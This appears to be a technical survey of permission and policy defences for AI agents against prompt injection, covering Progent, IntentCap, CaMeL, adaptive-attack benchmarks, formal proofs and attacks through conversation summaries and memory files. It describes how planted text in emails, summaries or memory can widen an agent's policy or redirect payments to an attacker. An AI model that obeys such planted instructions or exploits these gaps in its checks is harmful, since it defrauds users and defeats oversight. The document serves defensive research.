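| Read | Screen the text for planted instructions | Access to the folder or app | Only the reading functions this task needs | A quarantined model reads untrusted text | Attach labels on reading |
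| Draft | No extra step | Write access to one place | A drafting function that cannot send | A quarantined model may write the text | The draft inherits its sources' labels |
| Make a reversible change | A classifier checks the call | Write access to that file or app | A rule naming the object | A step in the plan | A trusted decision |
| Send | Confirmation for sensitive messages | A list of network destinations | A rule naming the recipient | A recipient from a trusted source | Recipients who may read the data |
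| Pay or delete | Confirmation every time | Confirmation that injected taps cannot reach | A rule fixing the payee and limit, or the file | A payee or file from a trusted source | A trusted decision and a trusted or endorsed target |
| Change permissions | Refusal | Only the user, outside the agent's session | Never part of a task's grant | Never a step in a plan | Only on the user's direct instruction |

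The grade of some actions depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible if the system keeps a copy, and a draft can leak data if previewing it loads an image from an attacker's web address. Changing permissions comes last because an assistant that could do it could give itself permission to do everything else on the list.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *AgenticOS*, their proposal for an operating system built around agents. An agent could carry out low-risk, reversible actions by itself, but would need a person's explicit confirmation for irreversible actions and real-world commitments.

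An assistant can receive many permissions in the first three grades without anyone knowing the task in detail. In their AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only functions in every task and had a model write rules for the rest. Wide reading access is still risky, because whatever the assistant has read could end up in a message it is allowed to send. Permissions for sending, paying and deleting are the hardest to set in advance, because the right grant includes a particular recipient, payee or file as well as a function.

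### Permissions fixed by the system's author

Someone who fixes the permissions before the system starts can check the whole policy for dangerous combinations. Planted text cannot alter the policy, because it is fixed before the assistant reads anything. This approach suits an agent with one job, such as paying a firm's suppliers.

With a general assistant, the author has to provide for every task the user might bring. If the possible tasks need the sets of permissions *N₁* to *Nₖ*, a fixed grant *G* has to contain all of them:

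```
G = N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ
```

Everything in *G* that a task doesn't need gives an attacker extra authority during that task. Alhindi's scripted attacker succeeded almost four times as often when the agent held every function as when it held only the functions the task needed. An author who doesn't know the task has to grant nearly every function. An assistant adding up last month's spending would therefore also hold the payment function, because the next request might be to pay a bill.

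The author can still forbid things that no task should involve, such as changing the assistant's own permissions. Progent does this with generic policies that apply to every task. A company's rules can take priority over a developer's, and a developer's over those written for a single task, so a lower-priority rule cannot allow what a higher-priority one forbids. These fixed prohibitions limit the worst outcomes, but they don't settle details that depend on the task, such as which account should receive today's payment.

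### Permissions granted by an ordinary act

Users often show what they want a program to access without answering a question about permissions. When someone opens a letter in a file picker, the system can give the program that file and no other. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues generalised this idea in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012). They proposed that the operating system provide buttons, called access control gadgets, for apps to include in their own windows. When the user presses a camera gadget, the app gets the camera for that purpose. The operating system draws and protects the button, so the app cannot press it or disguise it as something else. Photo pickers on current phones follow the same pattern, giving an app only the pictures the user chooses.

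For the electricity bill, the user could drag the email onto the assistant and choose the electricity company from a list of saved payees that the bank's software displays. Dragging the email gives the assistant access to that one message, and choosing the company lets it pay only that payee. The attacker's account is not on the list, so the planted paragraph cannot change where the money goes. Choosing a familiar name is also easier for the user than checking an account number in an approval prompt.

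IntentCap, the system of short-lived leases, applies this to agents. It limits the agent's authority to the files the user has selected, the destinations they have named and what they have explicitly approved. A model may give the agent part of that authority for a particular step but cannot add to it.

Choosing things by hand has limits, however. People use an assistant partly to find things they cannot point to, such as the one email that mentions a boiler inspection. A job with twenty steps might need twenty choices, and the user could then do it as easily without the assistant. A new supplier will not be on the list of payees, so the user has to enter the account number, and if they copy it from a fraudulent email, their own choice authorizes a payment to the attacker. An assistant that can simulate taps could also press the button or choose the payee itself, unless the operating system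 accepts only physical touches for those controls.

### Policies that a model writes from the request

A model can write the permissions after the user makes the request but before the assistant reads anything else. At that point, the model knows the task and has seen nothing an attacker could have planted. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, policies written this way and left unchanged cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. The researchers attribute this result to the clear goals in many of the benchmark's requests.

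Vague requests need a policy that changes during the task. For example, a user might ask the assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. From the request alone, the model writes a policy that allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack. The model proposes three more permissions, for reading mail, looking up the Slack account and posting a message.
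3. The lookup returns the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posting to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the instruction fools the model, it proposes permission to send email.

The objection to such updates is that the model has to read tool results to write them, so planted text can loosen the policy meant to contain it. Progent addresses this in two ways. First, a model decides whether the policy may need an update after seeing the tool call but not its result. If so, a model that can see the result drafts the new policy. Ordinary code then compares the two versions. Writing *A(P)* for the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, Progent accepts the new policy *P′* automatically only if

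```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

A solver checks this by looking for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If it finds one, the update expands the policy and needs approval. Step 3 above narrows the policy and takes effect at once, while steps 2 and 4 wait for approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals.

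This prevents a silent loosening, but somebody still has to distinguish Alice's genuine request in step 2 from the attacker's in step 4. In both cases, text in an email led the model to request broader permissions, and the solver cannot determine who wrote the email or whether the user would agree. Narrowing the policy can also cause harm. If the policy starts by allowing payments to anyone, planted text could lead the model to narrow it to the attacker's account. The solver would accept that update, and the policy would block the genuine payment and allow the fraudulent one.

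Updates made the assistant safer overall in the AgentDojo tests. Only 6% of them were expansions. The attack success rate was 1.0% when Progent approved every expansion automatically, compared with 2.5% when it made no updates, and the agent also finished more tasks. Refusing every expansion automatically was slightly safer still. However, AgentDojo's standard attack text is addressed to the agent and isn't designed to persuade a second model to change a policy, so these results are weak evidence against the objection.

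IntentCap meets the objection more strictly, by fixing which source may decide which part of an action. Suppose a user selects two PDF files and asks the agent to turn their tables into spreadsheets and report the result in a named project on a code-hosting site. Four sources contribute to the permission:

- The user's request supplies the goal, the two files and the project.
- The workflow's instructions supply the procedure of extracting, saving and reporting.
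- The tool's description supplies the functions the agent can call and the fields they take.
- Tool results and file contents supply values, such as the numbers in the tables.

A line of instructions hidden in one PDF directs the agent to report to the attacker's project instead. A model, which IntentCap assumes an attacker may control, proposes a lease with that project as its destination. The checker refuses the lease because it can't trace the destination to any words in the user's request. The same rule catches accidental errors, such as when an agent mistakes a table heading for the project's name. A valid lease covers a single report and expires after use.

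Under these rules, Alice's to-do list could not authorise a post to Slack, because the list is a tool result and the user's request never mentioned Slack. The user would have to add that destination. The prototype also does not let text that the user pastes into a request set a destination or an approval, since a stranger may have written it. An assistant following this rule would refuse to pay the account listed on the electricity bill, genuine or not, unless the user had chosen the payee.

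*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* reports that IntentCap wrongly accepted none of the 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from four benchmarks. When all four context sources were treated as one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. Keeping the sources separate therefore prevented most of the wrong acceptances. IntentCap also covered all 3,813 harmless actions tested, but those came from reference solutions, so no agent had to find its own way through a task. The closest test of whether a model can predict the right permissions used 24 leases that people had labelled by hand. IntentCap's policies matched all 24, a promising result from a small sample. The paper leaves attacks on a complete running agent to future work.

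AgenticOS would require the fullest declaration in advance. Before starting, an agent submits a manifest listing the documents it will read, the places it will write to, the websites and tools it will use, and the points where a person must confirm. The system then builds a runtime environment containing only the functions for those items, so an agent that did not declare network access would have no network function to call. If a task needs a new kind of function, the agent can help write one during development, but the function must pass review and be signed before any agent can use it.

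The proposal does not settle who decides what belongs in the manifest. The agent submits it, but Zhao and colleagues assume in their security analysis that manifests come from a trusted source. A model misled before it writes the manifest could declare too much, and they accept that no analysis can determine the true intent of arbitrary code. They describe a concept and report no measurements. Six of the seven authors work for companies in the Tencent group, which has a commercial interest in the proposal's idea that agents should call declared functions instead of operating apps through the screen.

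Such systems are hard to compare even when numerical results are available. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) point out that Progent and a similar system, Conseca, both control agents through policies but lack a shared formal basis. They propose one, with separate definitions of completeness (the system does its job when nobody attacks) and security (it withstands an attacker with stated powers). Kohno and co-author Roesner also helped develop user-driven access control.

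### A say for the app's owner

Companies whose apps the assistant uses also have an interest in its permissions, along with the user and the assistant's maker. When an assistant operates a banking app, the bank may have to deal with any resulting fraud, even though it never agreed to let the assistant use the app. The dispute over the Doubao phone assistant centered on whether companies in the bank's position should have to agree.

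ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, developed the assistant and built it into phones from ZTE's Nubia brand. It reads the screen and uses a system permission to inject taps, so it can operate an app without the developer's help. The first phone, an engineering prototype, came out in December 2025. According to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone*, users soon reported that the messaging app WeChat closed unexpectedly when the assistant operated it. A WeChat representative denied any specific action against the phone and suggested that the assistant may have triggered existing security controls.

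ByteDance mainly argued that the user had consented. According to a summary on DoNews' Chinese news page *豆包手机助手*, the Doubao team replied that users authorise the permission, start each operation themselves and can interrupt it, and that the assistant does not store what is on the screen. Two days later, the team restricted the assistant's use in financial apps, in some games and for inflating scores, while defending users' right to make reasonable use of AI.

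App owners objected on privacy and safety grounds. Pony Ma, chief executive of WeChat's owner Tencent, told employees that the company is "firmly opposed" to recording users' screens and uploading them to the cloud. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Ma Praises Alibaba’s Qwen Integration, Pulls Up ByteDance’s Doubao Phone* reports that Ma called the practice "extremely unsafe and irresponsible". Users had similar worries. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, describes a viral video in which a user's bank balance was visible on the phone and on other devices logged into Doubao.

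Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist quoted by SMU (Singapore Management University), expected agents to threaten apps' advertising revenue because people would spend less time in the apps. He was surprised that ZTE had granted such broad permissions without app developers' consent, and asked who would be responsible for an agent's mistakes. As a compromise, apps could offer agents a paid interface.

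When the consumer version went on sale in September 2026, ByteDance introduced the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets developers allow or refuse automation for a whole app, a page or an intended action. For the first 30 days, the assistant could operate only system apps, ByteDance's own apps and apps whose developers had agreed. After that, it could gradually start operating any app whose developer had not refused.

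*豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), criticised this for treating silence as consent. It contrasted SAEP with a Chinese financial-industry standard that forbids agents from reading or operating a financial app's screen without the institution's authorisation. ByteDance's own cloud business helped draft that standard. The commentary also objected that the assistant keeps the permission to inject taps everywhere. An app's refusal therefore works only if ByteDance keeps its promise, and that is weaker protection than a reference monitor outside the assistant's control.

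By mid-October, 151 apps had refused to connect to the Doubao phone assistant. Yicai Global reports that 65 belonged to the Tencent group and 23 to the e-commerce group Alibaba, and that the list included the payment service Alipay and several banks. The owners have not made their reasons public. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, suggests that they vary by type of app: private messages on social platforms, liability for payments and refunds in shops, identity checks at banks, and fairness in games. 吕 links the refusals of the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi to competition, since an outside assistant could use their services while keeping the customer.

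Users of the new phone with the Doubao assistant received one-minute bans from the game Honor of Kings for using third-party tools, although the Doubao team found that the assistant had not touched the game. 虎嗅网's *“全球首款AI智能体手机”玩不了《王者荣耀》* (2026) describes a reporter who got the same ban after playing by hand with automation off. It argues that the game's anti-cheating software reacted to the phone's capabilities rather than its actions. Yicai Global calls the cause unconfirmed. If 虎嗅网's explanation is right, other software may penalize users for a powerful permission even when the assistant leaves it unused, and the phone would need a way to prove that the assistant cannot act in a given app.

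Google leaves more of the decision to the user. *Android Computer Control*, from Android Developers, describes its framework for assistants that operate other apps. The assistant requests access to particular apps, and the user decides in a dialog whether to let it automate them. Those apps run on a virtual device and need no changes from their developers. The assistant can hand control back to the user, for example to confirm a transaction. The user's consent covers an app, not a payee, so the safety of the electricity payment would depend on the assistant handing back control for the user to confirm it.

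App owners know things that the other parties don't. A bank knows which button moves money and which payments its fraud team would question. If permissions were set by page and action, the bank could let an assistant read a bill but leave the payment to the customer. But an owner can also use a safety rule to keep out a competitor, and when it refuses access to a whole app, others can't tell from the refusal whether the motive was safety or competition. The owner's case for setting permissions is strongest for actions that are hard to reverse, where the bank may share the loss, and weaker for reading the customer's own bill. Private messages fall in between, because the people who wrote them also have an interest, and neither the user nor the app's owner can consent for them.

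### An experiment with tasks nobody foresaw

Most existing results come from clear requests. CapScope rarely underestimated what a job would need, but its tests covered only five small repair tasks. A better test would finalize the permissions first, then score them on tasks that the people who set them had not foreseen.

One group would write the tasks, including vague requests and jobs whose steps depend on what an email contains. A second group, with access only to the tool descriptions and a few sample tasks, would write a fixed policy. A model would write a policy for each new request before the agent read any data, and this would be tested both with and without later updates to the policy. Real users would grant permissions by choosing files and payees. Each arrangement would be tested with and without restrictions set by the app owners.

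For every task, an independent reviewer would list the permissions it needs (*N*), down to the recipient or file, and compare them with the permissions granted (*G*):

```
missing share = |N \ G| / |N|
excess share  = |G \ N| / |G|
```

The first number measures how much of the necessary authority the grant left out, and the second measures how much of the grant the task did not need. The testers should report both separately for each grade of action, because an unnecessary reading function and an unnecessary payment function are not equally dangerous. They would also count the tasks the agent finished and the times it needed a wider grant. To measure security, they could use a scripted attacker like Alhindi's.

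The sceptics would be wrong about most everyday use if policies written from the request alone left out only a small share of the permissions that unforeseen tasks needed, and if the script succeeded little more often against those policies than against grants from an answer key. If the share left out was large mainly for payments and messages, a designer could grant reading and drafting in advance and have the user choose the recipient. If it was large at every grade of permission, the sceptics would have a stronger case, because the assistant would have to keep asking for more authority after reading text from strangers.

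## Do the limits hold against attackers who know them?

A policy can fit its task exactly and still fail if an attacker finds a way round it. Most of the low attack success rates reported for limits outside the model come from fixed sets of attacks written before the defence existed, usually AgentDojo's standard text. Trained defences also did well on such tests, but did worse when Nasr and colleagues let attackers adapt. Narisetty and colleagues warn that designers of external limits may be repeating the mistake of relying on fixed tests.

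Defenders of these limits reply that persuasive text can't change the result of a deterministic check. A classifier reads the planted text, so an attacker can reword it until it passes. A rule that compares an account number with a saved one gives the same answer however convincing the email is. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the policy permits, tamper with something the check relies on, or avoid the check altogether. This holds for the check itself, but in many designs a model still writes the policy, assigns the labels or describes the screen, and an attacker can try to mislead that model.

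### Progent with a small model

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules for tool calls. They paired the first eight user tasks from each of AgentDojo's banking, Slack and office settings with every injection task. Their adaptive attack aimed only to get the model that updates Progent's policy to permit the attacker's call. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent.

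| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Attack success, office | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack success, average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2 | 27.1 | 25.8 |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth of its original rate, and the adaptive attack did not raise the average. The adaptive attack did slightly better than the standard one in banking, but only by about one case in 72. It did worse in Slack, which is odd because an attacker who adapts should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant for the policy model made the text less persuasive to the agent. If so, the 2.6% success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

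The office results are weak evidence about Progent, because the small model ignored the planted text there even without a defence. With those results excluded, the average attack success rates are about 39%, 6% and 4%, based on 16 user tasks. The three runs gave very similar results, but they repeated the same tasks and attack, so the similarity shows only that the result is repeatable.

A weak model can make a defence look better by failing at the attacker's task, but it may also write poorer rules than a strong model would. Progent's designers had earlier run their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o, and attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. Two teams have now attacked the part of Progent that depends on a model and failed to break it, which is a better early result than most trained defences had.

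Testing one attack template still can't establish an upper limit on how often attacks succeed. Narisetty and colleagues did not try attacks optimised with access to the model's weights, or attacks that use only functions the policy permits. The second omission is more worrying, because every scripted attack that got past Alhindi's kernel used only permitted functions. Narisetty's team works for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this type of design.

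### Attackers that adapt and tasks that change

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the attacker by having a model rewrite the planted text over six rounds. The model received only the number of times each version succeeded. They tested this attack against ten defences and five agent models. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, for GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings.

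| Defence | How it works | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6 | 52.4 | 66.7 |
| PIGuard | A classifier removes suspicious sentences | 0.0 | 28.0 | 43.9 |
| DataFilter | A model removes planted instructions | 12.6 | 33.4 | 64.9 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence of calls, with a model judging departures | 2.6 | 6.4 | 49.1 |
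| Progent | Rules for tool calls | 8.2 | 7.7 | 63.2 |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive arguments that come from untrusted content | 6.4 | 4.4 | 59.6 |
| CaMeL | A program written in advance, with value tags | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.3 |

The adaptive figure can be lower than the fixed one because AutoDojo had to produce a new text even where an old one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever text succeeded more often.

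These results favour the defenders' argument. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones, while attack success rates against Progent, ROPE and CaMeL barely changed. Across the five models, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.5% to 7.7% of the time against Progent and at most 1.8% of the time against CaMeL. However, AutoDojo's attacker adapts without being told which defence it faces. To save money, Ma and colleagues also had it practise against Progent and DRIFT with a different supporting model from the one used in the final test. An attacker who knew the whole set-up could probably do better.

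PIGuard was also weaker when the user's request left more unspecified. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into those that state the action and every detail, those that leave a detail to be read from a document (such as "pay the bill in this file"), and those that leave the action itself open (such as "do everything on my to-do list"). Adaptive attacks on GPT-4o mini with PIGuard succeeded in 17%, 31% and 54% of cases respectively. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE showed no such pattern on the three models that Ma and colleagues discuss most. With a fourth, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, attacks on Progent succeeded in 5 of the 24 cases (21%) that left the action open, compared with about 4% of the others. Five cases are few, but a request that leaves the action open provides the least information for writing a policy.

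Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own benchmark, also called AgentDyn, has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases. Every task requires a change of plan and includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

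With GPT-4o and no defence, the agent finished 53% of AgentDyn's tasks when it wasn't under attack, and 38% of attacks succeeded. With Progent, it finished 7% of tasks, and 1.7% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, it finished no tasks and no attacks succeeded, so the result doesn't show whether CaMeL is secure. Li and colleagues found that Progent's policy model struggled to choose among the larger set of tools, and that its errors built up until the policy blocked nearly everything useful. They used one fixed attack text, which they consider weak against the newest models, so AgentDyn mainly tests usefulness.

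Ma and colleagues then ran their adaptive attacker on AgentDyn. Its "daily life" tasks, which involve mail, downloads and bills, are the closest of any to what an operating-system assistant does. On these tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the agent and no defence, 40% of user tasks succeeded without attack, and 90.5% of attacks succeeded. With Progent, those figures fell to 5% and 28.5%. Progent's checks are deterministic, but they depend on the quality of their rules, and the rules a model had written here were poor.

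ROPE did much better on the same tasks: 35% were completed, and 4% of attacks succeeded. This suggests that a record of where an argument came from is more reliable than rules a model writes for a long list of tools. Ma and some of the same colleagues designed ROPE, though, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

### What a proof covers

No benchmark can show that every attack fails. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead defines security mathematically and proves results about it with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof.

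The definition compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never obeys untrusted text. Suppose two runs have the same attacker input and differ only in the user's private data. If the attacker sees something different in each, the agent has leaked. Dongol calls the real agent relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets *s₁* and *s₂*,

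```
an injection lets the attacker tell s₁ from s₂
   ⇒  some input to the reference agent also lets the attacker tell s₁ from s₂
```

For example, a user may authorise an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who obtains the calendar through an injection could have got it by asking for a meeting, so the definition allows this. It does not allow an injection that obtains a password-reset code, because the reference agent never sends the code to anyone.

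The main result, the fence theorem, is that the agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor permanently withdraws every function an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It covers an attacker who sees the messages they receive but cannot time them.

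Dongol also proved each of 25 small example agents secure or insecure. In one, the user approves sending a message without specifying its contents. That agent leaks information because an injected call can use up the approval before the intended message goes out. When the user approves the exact message, the attacker learns nothing from the messages sent, although their timing may still reveal something.

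The proofs leave out much of what an operating-system assistant does. They cover only leaks, so they don't address the false electricity payment, which need not reveal anything private. They also require a plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted text, which excludes assistants that choose each step as they go. If the fence withdrew the payment function when the email was opened, the user couldn't pay the bill. A monitor that refused every call would be perfectly secure under the proofs' definition of security, so the agent's usefulness needs a separate test.

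The definition can also count a complete leak as relatively secure. Suppose the assistant's job includes telling a caller whether a guessed code is right. For any two codes, some guess distinguishes them, so an injection that sends out the entire code still meets the definition. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules this out, and the fence theorem satisfies it.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to confirm that the conclusions follow from the definitions, but applying them to a real system requires further assumptions, such as that no action bypasses the monitor. Dongol lists seven for the agents in that study. They include the assumptions that every read and call passes through the monitor, that the attacker cannot see refusals, that a new session clears everything the model retains, and that outsiders cannot write to the sources the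 system trusts. Real products can easily break these assumptions. An agent with an unmonitored browser can read and make calls outside the monitor, and a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations lets outsiders write to it, so it is not a trusted source.

### Wrong labels, pasted text and misleading tools

Every system that tracks where data came from needs some program to label the data correctly when it arrives. Narisetty and colleagues found this step poorly specified in every design they reviewed. They note that in the deployed form of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. This reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. If the developer of a mail connector forgot to label the body of an email, the attacker's account number would enter the conversation as trusted data, and every later check would approve the payment despite working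 correctly.

The user's message is the one source that nearly all the designs trust, and people often paste things into it. Suppose an attacker has planted an account number in an email from the electricity company, and the user pastes that email into the chat and types "pay this". The account number is now part of the request. A planner isolated from the mailbox still reads it, a policy written from the request may name it as the payee, and its integrity label is "trusted". IntentCap is an exception because it does not let pasted text set a destination.

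An operating system could help more here than a chat app can, because it runs the clipboard. It could record which app the copied text came from and pass that label to the assistant. But it could not help a user who reads the number in the email and types it by hand.

Policies also assume that the checker can predict what a tool call will do. This is reasonable for a payment function with a field for the recipient, but much less so for an agent that writes shell commands. As *Tether* (2026) points out, one command can start other programs and touch files that it doesn't name. A secret may also pass through several temporary files before it leaves the computer, with each step looking harmless. Tether, a monitor for such agents, therefore tracks information from one command to the next, and it uses a policy engine verified in Lean. But even a verified engine needs an accurate account of what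 each command does to make correct decisions. Dongol's proofs don't cover malicious tools at all.

### Permissions after a conversation summary

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long conversation nears that limit, the harness has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. An assistant that runs all day would do this often.

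Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. Each time, the harness inserted the summary of the earlier conversation as a message from the user. The summary can include material from emails and web pages, so a system like Progent that takes its permissions from the latest user message may take them from an attacker's text.

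To measure the effect, the researchers let Progent write a new policy for each request, although it normally writes one per session. They did this because the agent finished the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions when the policy stayed fixed after the first request, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent rewrote the policy.

In banking tasks with a planted instruction, the summary led Progent to widen its policy in 21 of 30 cases and to name the attacker's account in 16. When the harness presented the same kind of summary as a tool result, no policy changed in 28 cases. The failure therefore depended on the harness attributing the summary to the user, not on the wording alone.

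Newer models summarise more carefully only when the attacker plants an instruction. In those tests, two recent models flagged the attacker's details as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept them. The same models mostly recorded a false fact, such as an account number, without comment when the attacker planted nothing else.

The most telling test resembles the electricity bill example. The user gave the assistant their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the assistant to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, or 59% when a stronger model, GPT-5.5, wrote them. Policies based on the user's own words never permitted it. In a follow-up, GPT-5.4-mini acted as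 the agent and completed the payment to the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

Fei and colleagues also prove that better summaries cannot fully solve this. Take a system that sees only text, with no record of who wrote which part. Let *p*(genuine) be the probability that it permits a payment to the account in a genuine document, and *p*(forged) the same for a forgery. Then

```
p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ TV
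```

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of document differ statistically. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. If a forged bill looks exactly like a real one, the system must pay both equally often, however good its model is.

The remedy gives the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but the policy writer receives only the user's messages, which a trusted part of the harness signs on arrival and copies word for word. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the policy permits nothing. In 40 attacked sessions, no attacker's action succeeded, even though the agent read the summary. Eight attacks on the mechanism itself also failed to get a forged or replayed message accepted.

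The remedy protects only the details the user has stated. If the user lets the assistant take the account number from the bill, the bound above applies again until something else confirms who sent the bill. The remedy also treats text the user pastes as the user's own words.

Other designs depend less on the user's latest message. CaMeL attaches its tags to values, and attacks on it after compaction succeeded in 3 of 36 cases. OpenAI has since changed Guardian, the model that reviews Codex's actions, to attribute summaries to the assistant from 15 October 2026. When Fei and colleagues rewrote a saved summary in the attacker's favour, the old version of Guardian approved 5 of 33 harmful calls and the new version approved none.

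### Permissions that come back from memory

Memory files cause the same confusion across sessions. In Claude Code, for example, an agent can edit a project instruction file, the kind of file that let attacks past CapScope, and the harness will load it as a user message in the next session. Fei and colleagues built a simple filter that ignores anything marked as a summary. It worked as well as their signed messages within one session, but failed when an attacker could replay old messages through a file the agent could write to.

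In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) apply the dual-model design to memory, so the planner sees only references to untrusted content stored there. Before a value is released, the user or a checking model must endorse it on a screen that shows the exact value, its source and the original request. They prove, in a proof checked with Lean, that every argument reaching a sensitive function was either typed by the user or endorsed for that function. On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which text planted in one session takes effect in a later one, no attack succeeded with the recommended checkers.

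The proof assumes that the source labels are right, that nobody can alter stored items, and that the screen shows them accurately. It also treats whatever passes the endorsement step as trusted. Jiang and colleagues have reduced every memory attack to a single endorsement decision that someone can inspect later. But an endorsement never expires and is not limited to one task or purpose. If the user endorses the false account number for the payment function once, the assistant can use it again next month without asking.

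### What a convincing test would include

Narisetty and colleagues propose a test in which the attacker knows the policy in force. The attacker would try to forge the source of data, win the user's endorsement, and leak data through side channels. Testers would report attack success, the share of tasks completed, the number of endorsement requests, and the added overhead.

The evidence since then suggests several additions:

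- Some attacks should use only permitted functions, with the attacker changing a payee, a recipient or a file.
- A script like Alhindi's should replace the model in part of the test.
- Tasks should include open requests and long lists of tools, since Progent's rules were weakest there.
- Sessions should run long enough for the harness to summarise them, and should continue the next day from memory.
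- Some inputs should arrive with missing labels or as text the user has pasted.
- People who did not design the defence should write the attacks, with enough time and computing power to improve them.

Testers should also record how each successful attack got through. If it used a permitted payment function, the designer needs to narrow that permission. If it relied on a mislabelled email or a summary attributed to the user, the harness may be at fault rather than the rule. If it misled a model that writes policies, the designer has to stop using the model for that decision or have something more reliable confirm it.

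## What the limits cost in finished tasks and interruptions

A limit that stops an attack can also block, slow or interrupt work the user wanted. The table compares such drawbacks across the main published designs. It starts from a list that Narisetty and colleagues compiled from the designers' own papers. The list includes RTBAS, which uses a model to help track labels, and FORGE, which checks actions against logical rules. Ma and colleagues measured the drop in finished tasks with Progent, *CapLite* (2026) measured Progent's token use, and Kolluri and colleagues measured the price of running FIDES. Most of the other figures come from each system's designers. An arrow leads from the result without the protection to the result with it, and a dash means no comparable figure is available.

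| System | What it enforces | Where | Works with existing agents unchanged | Tasks finished | Extra cost | Attacks that still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | Separation of planner and untrusted text | A controller | No | Design only | Design only | Design only |
| CaMeL | Fixed steps and value tags | A special interpreter | No | 84% → 77%, under attack | 2.8 times the input tokens | None within its threat model |
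| FIDES | Integrity and confidentiality labels | The planning loop | No | 84% → 50% | 1.6 to 4.3 times the price of basic labelling | None |
| Progent | Rules on tools and arguments | Between agent and tools | Yes | Up to 7 points fewer | 2.3 times the tokens | 39.9% → 1.0% |
| Conseca | A policy written for each request | Between planner and executor | No | – | – | – |
| RTBAS | Labels | Before each tool call | Partly | About 2% fewer | – | – |
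| FORGE | Logical rules | Before each action | Yes | – | – | – |
| seL4 prototype | Functions each agent may call | The kernel | No | 68% → 58% | Not measured | 48% → 7% |
| CapScope | Files and commands for each helper agent | The harness | No | 96% → 91% | 2.2 times the time | 63% → 4% |
| COBRA | Limits on each branch of a plan | A network proxy | No | 51% → 39% | – | None |
| SA-CUA | What the planner may see on screen | Between screen and planner | No | 58% → 31% | – | None |

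The rows can't be ranked because the models, test suites and units differ. CaMeL, for example, finished 77% of AgentDojo tasks with o3, but only 30% with the weaker GPT-4o mini in a test reported in *AgentSys* (2026). Waiting time can also grow much faster than token use. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL averaged 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than ten times as long as an unprotected agent. On 17 desktop tasks, Foerster and colleagues paid $5.40 to run CaMeL and $76.07 to run FIDES. One likely reason is that FIDES calls its planner at every step, while CaMeL's planner writes the whole program at the start.

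*CapLite* compares defences more fairly because it ran several on the same test with 15 small models. Progent finished the most tasks under attack (40.6%) but let through 676 attacks. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 and finished about 29% of tasks. The paper's own system, also called CapLite, finished about as many tasks as CaMeL and let through no attacks. It used 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the unprotected agent, so protection does not have to make an agent more expensive to run. However, the small models finished few tasks under any of these defences, and the trade-offs could be different with a stronger model.

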